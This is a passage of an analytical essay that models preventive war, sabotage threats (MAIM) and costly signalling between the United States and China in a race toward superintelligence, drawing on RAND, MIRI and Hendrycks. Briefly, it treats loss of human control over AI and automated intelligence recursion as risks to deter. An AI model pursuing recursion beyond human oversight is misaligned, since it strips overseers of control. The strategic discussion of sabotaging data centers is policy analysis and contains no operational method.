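*The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay, 2005) objects that unequal priors explain too little, and compares the claim that nations fight because their priors differ to the claim that nations fight because they like to. The paper also shows that states with a common prior can disagree more than one might expect. In one example, two countries with different background knowledge both give country A a one-in-three chance of winning. After they learn the same fact, one country's estimate stays at one in three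 while the other's rises to one in two. Washington and Beijing could therefore watch the same AI breakthrough and disagree more afterward, even if they had started from the same prior.

The commitment argument still works if priors differ. It never required disagreement, and a state deciding whether to attack acts on its own forecast of the shift in power. Even under a common prior, the mutual optimism theorem does not rule out such an attack on a leader, because it applies only to wars that both sides choose, and one side can start a preventive war alone. A believer and a doubter might also agree exactly on who would win a war today and disagree only about next year.

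### The threshold for an attack

Suppose a laggard puts the chance that its rival's lead will become decisive at *q*. If that happens, it loses *L*. A preventive war would cost it *w* and would be certain to stop the rival. The laggard attacks if

*q* × *L* > *w*.

If *L* is 100 and *w* is 30, attacking is worthwhile only when *q* is above 0.3. A doubter with a *q* of 0.05 expects to lose 5 by waiting, and so ignores the project. A doubter who has come to share the believer's view, with a *q* of 0.5, expects to lose 50 and attacks. The table applies these numbers to the four pairings of leader and laggard.

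| The leader | The laggard | Laggard's expected loss from waiting | What the laggard does | What the leader is likely to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believes | believes | 50 | Attacks, unless the leader can reassure it | An attack |
| doubts | doubts | 5 | Ignores the project | No attack |
| believes | doubts | 5 | Ignores the project | An attack, if it thinks the laggard shares its view |
| doubts | believes | 50 | Attacks | No attack |

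Attacks can fail, and a rival may have copies of its models elsewhere. If an attack has a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold doubles to 0.6 and the convert stays at peace. If the chance is below 30 percent, the laggard should not attack even if it is certain that the lead will be decisive. The laggard would lose less from sabotage than from war, so the threshold for sabotage is lower. This is one reason some strategists want to make the threat of sabotage standing policy.

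A laggard that doubts the lead will be decisive can also change its mind quickly. To move its estimate from 0.05 to the threshold of 0.3, it needs evidence that is about eight times as likely if the lead will be decisive as it is otherwise. One test result with a ratio of four to one, like the laboratory test imagined earlier, would raise the estimate to 0.17. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to 0.46. The laggard could therefore ignore one breakthrough and attack after the next.

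Powell describes a similar path to war in 1939. British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. His occupation of what was left of Czechoslovakia gave them better information, which brought war closer by making them increasingly confident that they faced an adversary they would rather fight than satisfy.

### Why a doubting leader is in danger

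A leader that doubts a fast takeoff has little reason to reassure a laggard that expects one, because it does not see what the laggard fears. The earlier example shows how this causes an avoidable war. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war will rise only from 50 to 55 percent. Fighting now is still worth 4 to the laggard, and fighting next year would be worth 3.5 then, or 3.15 today. The laggard will therefore keep the peace if it gets at least 0.85 of this year's benefits.

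A leader that foresees the shift can make that offer. A leader that expects no shift thinks war will still be worth 4 to the laggard next year, or 3.6 today, so it offers only 0.4 to bring the total to 4. The laggard, which expects the shift, values this offer at 3.55. That is less than the 4 it expects from war now, so it attacks.

The leader could have prevented the attack without changing its mind about AI. If it would also lose 1 in a war, it too expects 4 from fighting. By its own forecast, giving up 0.85 for one year and then returning to normal terms is worth 5.55. It would have made this concession if it had known what the laggard believed, so the war comes from the leader's mistaken belief about the laggard's beliefs.

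A laggard could try to warn the leader, but the leader may not believe the warning. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this whether or not it was true, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A leader that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would be even more likely to dismiss a threat of war over it as a bluff.

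Once the leader does know, the disagreement may help the two strike a bargain. Suppose the leader promises that if its lead ever becomes decisive, it will share enough of the gains to cut the laggard's loss from 100 to 55. A laggard with a *q* of 0.5 then expects to lose 27.5, just less than it would lose in a war. A leader that gives a decisive lead a 2 percent chance expects to give up only 0.9 (0.02 × 45).

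The leader would have to keep its promise only if it turned out to be wrong about takeoff, but by then it would have the power to break it. In this example, the laggard has to be about 89 percent sure that the leader would keep the promise. If the laggard's *q* were 0.35, about 32 percent would be enough.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States could make such promises credible, reaches a similar conclusion. If adversaries are very confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, reassuring them may take a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. According to the paper, adversaries would more realistically remain quite uncertain, and restraint might then keep their fears below the level that leads to preventive war.

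### How likely an attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies them to three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

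That second finding implies that the leader is more likely to attack than the laggard. A leader that believes its monopoly is decisive has much to lose if the laggard catches up, and AGI may also have reduced the losses the leader would suffer in a war. The leader could then launch a preventive attack to protect its monopoly, even if the laggard doubts that the monopoly is decisive and is building the same technology for ordinary reasons.

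*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) sees more danger before anyone has a monopoly. It argues that if superintelligence could provide a decisive military advantage, states would rationally see a rival's project as an existential threat that justifies military intervention. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States seriously considered a similar step in the early 1960s, when it weighed crippling China's nuclear program. But leaders who doubt that superintelligence could provide such an advantage have no reason, on this argument, to attack.

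Fearon rejects it too, for states with well-protected nuclear forces. His essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that AGI would not let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defense against them. Either task would be extremely complex and impossible to test under real conditions. The defender could also respond with decoys, random movements, computers kept off networks and other ways to deliver its warheads. So even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear rival. Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

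If he is right, nuclear weapons discourage a preventive attack by making the war more destructive, which raises *w*, and a decisive lead less likely, which lowers *q*. But *q* is the laggard's own estimate. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe the technology can do, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may decide to act while it still has one. Mueller suggests that states can avert attacks by hardening and hiding their projects, by threatening to retaliate, or by reassuring their rivals. Threats work less well against cyberattacks and sabotage, since the victim may not know who is responsible. A leader that doubts AGI will be decisive may not think to do any of these things.

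*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) suggests that preventive war may be less likely because policymakers with no concrete evidence of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's program, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if the other side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A government might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

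Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair objection to confidence that deterrence will survive, but it gives just as little reason to be confident that deterrence will fail. A government therefore has to choose a value of *q* with almost no evidence, and its general outlook on AI will probably determine which value it chooses.

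Rendall and colleagues warn that the complacency that leads states to dismiss superintelligence may also lead them to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

Anyone who advises a government therefore faces what Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes as a trap. Telling officials how powerful AI may become could make them more inclined to attack, but leaving them uninformed means hoping that the machines will somehow bring stability when they arrive. In the threshold model, the effect of informing officials depends largely on which side learns first. If both sides start as doubters and only the laggard becomes convinced, any attack would surprise the leader. If the leader becomes convinced too, the laggard still has a reason to attack, but the leader now has a reason to offer it a better alternative.

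## Threatening sabotage when the rival doubts decisive advantage

A leader that doesn't see an attack coming can't avoid it by slowing down or offering terms. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would replace the surprise with a standing threat. Any state that tried to build superintelligence on its own would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat's success depends on what each side believes about AI and about the other side, so a belief gap can make it fail.

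### The proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state would threaten its rivals' survival whether it gained sole control of a superintelligence or lost control of one, so the rivals would rather disable the project than wait to see how it turned out. They could begin with covert interference, escalate to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and finally threaten wider hostilities. A state that expected this response would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence.

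The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks first because the other could still destroy it in return. A race to AGI has no such deterrent, as Tan shows in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, a nuclear power that waits survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the more it must expect to gain from a first strike to justify one. A state racing to AGI is not safe if it waits, and no second strike is possible, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its choice. Under MAIM, the laggard would act earlier, while it still can.

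MAIM is a threat to act first, whereas MAD is a threat to retaliate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They want it to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs does AI research with no human involvement.

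MAIM is partly a forecast of what states will do and partly advice about what they should do. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the forecast into three premises, taking the United States as the leader. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The second is that this expectation leads China to interfere with American projects enough to delay them by at least six months. The third is that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives the first premise about a 70 percent chance and the other two about 60 percent each, which multiply to about 25 percent.

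The first premise is about what China believes. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. Someone who gave the first premise a 20 percent probability and kept Delaney's other figures would put the probability of the whole forecast at only about 7 percent.

### Why both sides have to believe it

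Sabotage would harm the side that uses it less than war would, but it still has a downside, mainly the risk of retaliation. Take the laggard from the threshold model, which would lose 100 if its rival's lead became decisive, and suppose that sabotage is certain to work but would lose it 15. A doubter who puts the chance of such a lead at 5 percent expects to lose only 5 by doing nothing, so it has no reason to act. It might threaten sabotage anyway, but a pursuer who knew of its doubts would have no reason to take the threat seriously. A believer who puts the chance at 50 percent would rather lose 15 than face an expected loss of 50, so its threat is credible.

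Now take the state that is considering the project. Suppose it gains 50 if its rival leaves it alone, loses 40 if the rival sabotages it, and gets nothing if it never starts. If *s* is its estimate of the chance of sabotage, going ahead is worth

50(1 − *s*) − 40*s* = 50 − 90*s*.

The threat deters the pursuer only if *s* is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. If believers always strike, doubters never do, and the pursuer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is a believer, then *s* is only 30 percent. Going ahead is then worth 23 to the pursuer, so it starts.

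The rival may then change its mind. In the example above, a laggard switches from ignoring the project to sabotaging it once it gives a decisive lead a 15 percent chance. The single test result that raised the doubter's estimate to 17 percent would therefore be enough to trigger sabotage, though not war. The doubter would strike without having made a threat, because it had no reason to make one before that result. The pursuer would lose 40 and the laggard 15, and a believable warning at the outset would have prevented both losses.

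A farsighted pursuer might expect its rival to change its mind, because if the pursuer is right about takeoff, its own success will produce the evidence that convinces the rival. If there is a 30 percent chance that the rival already believes, the pursuer should hold back when it thinks a doubting rival has more than about a 37 percent chance of being convinced in time to strike. But it could also lower that chance by hiding its progress. A belief gap therefore gives a believer a strong reason for secrecy, which makes MAIM harder to operate.

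A late warning is also less effective. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that halts its program loses much the same as one whose program is sabotaged. This objection doesn't apply to a state that has yet to begin, but it gets stronger as the project grows. If the pursuer loses 20 by stopping halfway, the threatened sabotage has to be 78 percent likely to succeed before stopping is the better choice. If it loses 40, as much as it would from sabotage, even a certain attack gives it no reason to stop. A rival that takes years to become convinced may therefore make a credible threat too late for it to be useful.

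The pursuer can also be the state that doubts AI will bring a decisive advantage. A state building large data centers for ordinary commercial returns might expect to gain only 10, so a 20 percent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it. But such a state is hard to warn, because it doesn't think of its data centers as a bid for superintelligence and may not realize that the threat applies to them.

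### Shared beliefs, and whether they will come by themselves

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the general objection in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM can slow AI development without a fight only if the main decision-makers think that going ahead carries a serious risk of sabotage or military escalation. They will think so mainly if they believe their adversaries see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or decisive. The people MAIM is supposed to restrain therefore have to "already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a warning from nuclear security that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

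Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that theoretical interest in superintelligence is not enough to prompt hostile action. A government would first need very high confidence that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Training AI is currently a normal, legitimate activity, unlike firing missiles at data centers. They also list seven features that make MAD work. One is that both sides understand how it works, which they find is not yet true of MAIM.

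Hendrycks and Khoja expect the beliefs to spread. They say many American national security analysts already know these arguments, and Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. It takes little excuse for intelligence agencies to spy on a rival's AI projects or for military cyber units to prepare attacks on them. Norms can also change; many people in 1930 would have found MAD absurd. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in favor of MAIM, likewise expects it to become the default "as nations wake up to this possibility".

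A state that doubts decisive advantage may have the spies and cyber units needed for sabotage without having the will to use them. Having these means makes a late change of mind more dangerous. A government with plans ready could strike within days, whereas an unprepared one would need time to act on its new belief, and the pursuer might hear about it in that time.

Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the American nor the Chinese government currently seems to think in MAIM's terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese official thinking describe experts who see a gradual contest, in which applying and spreading AI matters as much as having the best model, and who don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks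 why states aren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, beyond export controls. Mazarr's account suggests that neither side is yet afraid enough of losing to do so.

Fear of an accident could give some doubters another reason to sabotage a rival. A state can doubt that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage and still worry that a careless rival will lose control of its system. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even the allies of a state attempting an intelligence recursion would be gravely concerned for this reason. If the doubter in the example saw a 12 percent chance of a disaster that meant a loss of 100, on top of its 5 percent chance of a rival gaining a decisive lead, sabotage would be worthwhile even at a loss of 15. However, many doubters dismiss both dangers on the same grounds, so they would lack this motive too.

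### Red lines and what a rival can see

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the red line, and others must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The state making the threat needs a credible capability and will to act. The harm it threatens must outweigh what the target would gain by crossing the line, and the target must base its decisions on what it stands to gain and lose.

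MIRI considers the red lines the weakest part of MAIM. AI's contribution to AI research grows smoothly, so a state can move toward full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training run. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI calls this circular because the threat depends on a red line that outsiders can't monitor without inspections. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

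Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too poorly defined to be a useful threshold, but they think governments can start with a rough line and clarify it through talks. If the talks fail, the first, milder acts of sabotage can show that a state has crossed a line.

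Threatening sabotage works better when both states expect superintelligence soon than when only one does. Both sides already understand what a nuclear response to a cyberattack would mean and why a state might order one. But a state that thinks superintelligence is far off may take a minor act of sabotage for ordinary espionage or commercial rivalry, repair the damage and carry on. Its rival would then escalate, thinking the state had understood the warning and chosen to ignore it.

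A rival that doubts decisive advantage may also have too little time to change its mind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that each state must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project faster than the other can complete it. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, while MIRI notes that others consider a much faster one plausible. Suppose the recursion takes eight months, and a rival needs two months to detect it and three to organize a response. A rival that already believes in decisive advantage has three months to spare, but one that doubts it must change its mind within that time, and governments rarely revise their views that quickly.

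MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, and a state enforcing the limit would have more time to act. But the limit would also delay some of AI's other benefits for everyone. A doubter expects those benefits and doesn't expect the catastrophe, so it would see the delay as the policy's main effect. It would therefore have even less reason to punish violations of an earlier red line, or to accept the limit itself.

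### Whether the threat would cause the war it is meant to prevent

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could answer a Chinese threat of sabotage with a threat of its own. Under the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. American leaders might also think China was bluffing. Delaney mentions China's history of "final warnings" that came to little, though he thinks gradual escalation could show that China was serious.

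Sabotage may also be too ineffective to deter a pursuer. MIRI expects that attacks on a project would usually only delay it, because developers can return to an earlier version of a model or move work elsewhere. If sabotage stopped the pursuer in the example only half the time, *s* could never reach 5/9, so the pursuer would not be deterred even if it were certain that its rival would attack. To deter it, the rival would also have to threaten targets other than the AI project, which MIRI considers far more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

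Another reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to weaken over time is that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance without very large data centers. Until then, improved security may rule out milder forms of sabotage and leave missile strikes as the only threat. They imagine a state that risks nuclear escalation to destroy a data center because it wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system there. They still don't reject deterrence, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, they can't say whether a race or deterrence would raise it more, and deterrence might buy time for safety research.

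Rehman and colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity. Rendall and colleagues describe an added danger if the sabotage is covert: a state that doesn't know its opponent has already compromised its systems might enter a confrontation overestimating its chances in a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would have these reasons to attack each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They see MAIM as a way to manage the danger through agreed steps of escalation, inspections and continuing talks. They also think a threat can help even if it doesn't stop a determined pursuer, since the pursuer may choose a less alarming method or spend research money on defenses instead. This is a good answer if both sides are believers, because they would be dangerous to each other even without MAIM. If one side is a doubter,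 that danger may not exist yet, and MAIM could help create it.

### Threats and talks in 2026

The most explicit American call for a threat in 2026 came from Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. In *Superpowers and AGI*, he urged Washington to plan for extreme measures against Chinese data centers if Beijing was about to reach AGI. Wilkins (2026) reported the proposal in September in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French account of the same report.

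Such a report shows Beijing that some Americans think AGI would be decisive. It doesn't commit an American president to anything, so it should raise Beijing's estimate of *s* only a little. It may do more to convince Chinese readers, many of whom see the technology as a commercial matter, that Americans would attack over it.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Washington and Beijing agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at their summit in Beijing in May. Former American officials said that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. MAIM depends on this kind of knowledge, but talks can also weaken it. A state that takes superintelligence seriously may learn from them that its rival really does think it a fantasy, and so is unlikely to stop that state from building it.

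### Deterrence across a belief gap

A doubter could make a conditional threat while still doubting. It could announce that it would treat the project as a threat to its survival if it saw specified evidence of an intelligence recursion. If it gives such evidence a 5 percent chance of ever appearing, and acting would lower its payoff by 15, making the threat lowers its expected payoff by only 0.75. The threat is also more believable than a doubter's ordinary threat, because the evidence that triggers it would change the doubter's mind and make it want to act.

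The pursuer expects a fast takeoff, so it finds the same promise alarming. If it sees a 90 percent chance that the evidence will appear in time and a 70 percent chance that its rival would then follow through successfully, it puts the chance of sabotage at 63 percent and holds back. The disagreement helps here, because the doubter can readily make a promise that it doesn't expect to have to keep, while the pursuer expects the evidence that would trigger it. The promise works only if the two sides can agree on what would count as evidence and the pursuer can't hide it.

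Barnett and Scher suggest agreements that could help with the second condition, such as tracking AI chips before anyone has a secret project to protect, or banning data centers in bunkers. They also propose dismantling some data centers and chip plants to lengthen the time a state would need to break out, much as the naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Arms control of this kind could eventually become a verified halt. A doubter might accept the tracking because it would give up little, but it would probably refuse to dismantle anything.

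Other proposals do without the threat of sabotage. Mazarr recommends that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs, reassure each other, and make their societies and AI infrastructure harder to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down, and they intend their strategy to work whatever course AI takes. Resilience suits a belief gap better than MAIM does, because a doubter has ordinary reasons to protect its power grid and data centers. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening AI projects against sabotage can look like a drastic escalation. To a believer who relies on MAIM, a doubter that buries its data centers for safety would appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. The two countries would therefore have to make Mazarr's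 promises of restraint before hardening their projects, and the believer would have to trust the doubter's promise.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's scheme would be simplest to operate if the doubting rival came to believe that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Delaney lists raising China's concern about superintelligence as a policy for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, and reassuring China as one for people who prefer the race. His figures suggest that raising China's concern is risky. If the chance that China expected to be disempowered rose from 20 to 90 percent, the chance that MAIM stopped the United States would rise from about 7 to 32 percent, but the chance that China interfered and the United States refused to back down would also rise, from about 5 to 22 percent. Both outcomes become more likely in the same proportion, unless something also makes the United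 States more willing to compromise.

If the doubter learns that superintelligence would be decisive, it has a reason both to sabotage its rival and to build its own. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's exercises who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. If the doubter learns instead that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, it still has a reason to stop its rival but less reason to build its own, so it can offer to stop as well. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China agreed to do the same.

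The danger of losing control is therefore probably the safer lesson to teach, and it is best taught early. If a state becomes worried before anyone has started a project, it can explain its fears while the pursuer can still stop without giving anything up. If it becomes worried only when it sees a rival's project working, the pursuer has the most to lose by stopping and the worried state has the least time to explain itself.

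## Signalling models: what it does to tell a rival that AGI is near

A state that warns its rival about losing control of AI also tells it that AI is becoming very powerful. The warning implies that the danger is large, which encourages both sides to hold back, and that the gains from AI are large, which encourages the rival to race or attack. The sender cannot make the rival accept both claims.

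### The prize and the danger

In the RAND race model, with the numbers used earlier, a country starts a race when it thinks the danger is less than a fifth of the prize. A doubter that puts the prize at 20 and the danger at 10 does not start one. Suppose its rival tells it that the prize is 100 and the danger 25. If the doubter believes both claims, it still holds back, because the danger is a quarter of the prize. If it believes only the claim about the prize, it puts the danger at a tenth of the prize and starts a race.

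A rival has some reason to believe only the claim about the prize, because the sender's own data centers support it. It may take the talk of danger for a trick. Even a rival that accepts the danger may keep racing. Rendall and colleagues think officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is more hopeful, because it finds signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which makes a moratorium more likely to serve each state's own interest.

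*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses a model of two laboratories to show that even proof of danger can lead a rival to speed up. One laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Publication lets outsiders protect themselves, for example by patching software, but the other laboratory also reads the warning and decides whether to speed up. Although the warning contains nothing about the first laboratory's progress, the rival can infer that its project is probably advanced, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.

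In Ding's example, a laboratory with such a finding has a 70 percent chance of being advanced, against 10 percent for one without. Speeding up adds 10 to the rival's payoff if the first laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. It also subtracts 3, or 6 if the hazard is real. If laboratories had to publish every finding, the rival would believe a warning and still speed up, because the average gain of 7 would exceed the loss of 6.

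When publication is voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often than others because they lose more if the rival chases them. In one version of the example, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with a finding report it, compared with 28 percent of other laboratories with a finding. A warning leads the rival to speed up 61 percent of the time. Larger rewards for reporting produce more warnings but also more chasing, and beyond a certain point public warnings make an accident more likely.

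If a doubter could gain at most 8 from speeding up, instead of 10, it would never do so. Even after a warning, speeding up would be worth only 5.6 to it, less than the cost of 6. But if it also thought the hazard added only 1 to the cost, the total cost would be 4, and a warning could lead it to speed up. It is therefore safe to warn a doubter only if it takes the danger seriously.

Ding finds that a confidential channel to defenders makes a public warning much less likely to start a chase, cutting the chance from 61 to 8 percent in the example. Such a channel is useful for fixing software, but a government that wants joint restraint has to tell the rival.

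### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government's statement that AGI is near and dangerous is cheap talk if nothing backs it up, since a false statement is as easy to make as a true one. Suppose a sincere sender would gain 30 from joint restraint, while a bluffer, which plans to carry on once its rival slows down, would gain 15 from deceiving it. Because both have a reason to give the warning, a listener who thought beforehand that the sender had a 40 percent chance of being sincere should still think so afterward.

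The sender can make the warning informative by giving something up to send it, and any sacrifice between 15 and 30 separates sincere senders from bluffers. At a sacrifice of 20, the sincere sender still gains 10 while the bluffer would lose 5, so only the sincere sender makes it. At 10 both would make it, and at 35 neither would.

This works only because the sincere sender has more to gain. If a successful bluff would win a decisive lead worth 60, the bluffer would accept a larger sacrifice than the sincere sender would, and no sacrifice could show the rival which one it faced. A doubter can also still think a sincere sender is mistaken.

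In practice, the sacrifice might be a delayed release. But a laboratory can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that these internal capabilities become visible only after a lag. A bluffer would therefore lose sales but little progress. Giving up chips is more convincing because it also slows research.

Inspections should deter a bluffing state most, since they could expose what it is doing, but they also burden an honest one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even joint research on AI-enabled cyberattacks might require a state to tell its rival in detail how its digital infrastructure works.

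*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) derives how strict inspections must be to deter cheating and how burdensome they can be before a side refuses to join. In its model, a state that catches its rival cheating in time goes back to racing, so the rival gains from cheating only if it isn't caught in time. Suppose that, compared with a race, mutual restraint is worth 30 more to each side and undetected cheating is worth 60 more to the cheater. Inspections must then have at least a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time, and they must lower each side's payoff by no more than 30. A doubter that expected to gain only 5 from restraint would refuse any inspections that lowered its payoff by more than 5.

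### What heavy spending reveals

Doubters may also spend heavily on AI, so spending is a weak signal of what a state believes. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state is a believer. If 90 percent of believers and 60 percent of doubters would build enormous data centers, seeing the state build them raises the rival's estimate to only 39 percent. If only 10 percent of doubters would build them, perhaps because the data centers are in bunkers and lose money, the estimate rises to 79 percent.

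*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains why such ambiguity tends to persist. China's push for control in the South China Sea could be about natural resources or national identity, which matter little to the United States, or about regional military power and shipping routes, which matter a great deal. A state with threatening aims has an incentive to claim a harmless motive. A believer seeking a decisive lead would therefore describe its data centers as commercial, as would a state whose data centers really were commercial.

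The rival may not accept that companies act for themselves, either. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on how Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently linked the company's capabilities to American state power.

Yoder also argues that states find it harder to show good intentions than willingness to fight. A state that arms to show its resolve gets weapons it can use, while one that disarms to reassure a rival becomes more vulnerable, including to third parties. Something similar probably applies to AI. A believer can show that it expects a large prize by building data centers it wants anyway, but it has to give something up to show that it fears a large danger. Rivals will therefore tend to see much more evidence of the prize than of the danger.

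*Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends practicing signals in exercises with competitors as well as allies, because signals can confuse their audience.

### Promising not to use a decisive lead

A leader that expects a decisive advantage may instead want to promise not to use it to destroy its rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest model such a promise from the United States as a game. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage and is either restrained or aggressive. State B does not know which, but both states start from the same probability that A is restrained.

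A chooses a signal first. B sees it and decides whether to start a preventive war. If B stays at peace, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against B. In a war, each side loses *c*. If A uses its advantage, B loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*, and an aggressive A gains *V*<sub>D</sub>, while a restrained A gains nothing. If A leaves its advantage unused, both get zero. For illustration, let *c* be 30, *V*<sub>B</sub> 100 and *V*<sub>D</sub> 80.

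Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two kinds of costly signal, tied hands and sunk costs. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds installment costs and reducible costs. The four differ in whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the final cost depends on the sender's actions.

| Kind of cost | When A pays | Possible example | Result with these numbers |
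|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Both types keep the promise if breaking it costs at least 80 |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI respect other states' sovereignty | No cost separates the types |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | No cost separates the types |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Chips held abroad as a deposit | Both types keep the promise if the deposit is at least 80 |

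Sunk costs fail as a signal because the aggressive type gains more from peace. A restrained A would give up as much as 30 to avoid the war, while an aggressive A would give up as much as 110, because peace also lets it gain 80 by dominating B. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore also deter the restrained type. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tied hands and deposits can work without revealing A's type, because they give even an aggressive A a reason to keep its promise. They can separate the types only if an aggressive A would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. With these numbers, that fear would have to count for at least 30 in an aggressive A's payoff, and A would have to lose at least 110 by breaking its promise.

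Patell and Guest doubt that a public pledge could impose such a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have little leverage over a state with a decisive advantage. A deposit avoids both problems. The United States could keep chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Quek's experiments also support using reducible costs, which were the only kind that made a signal more credible even when the cost was low.

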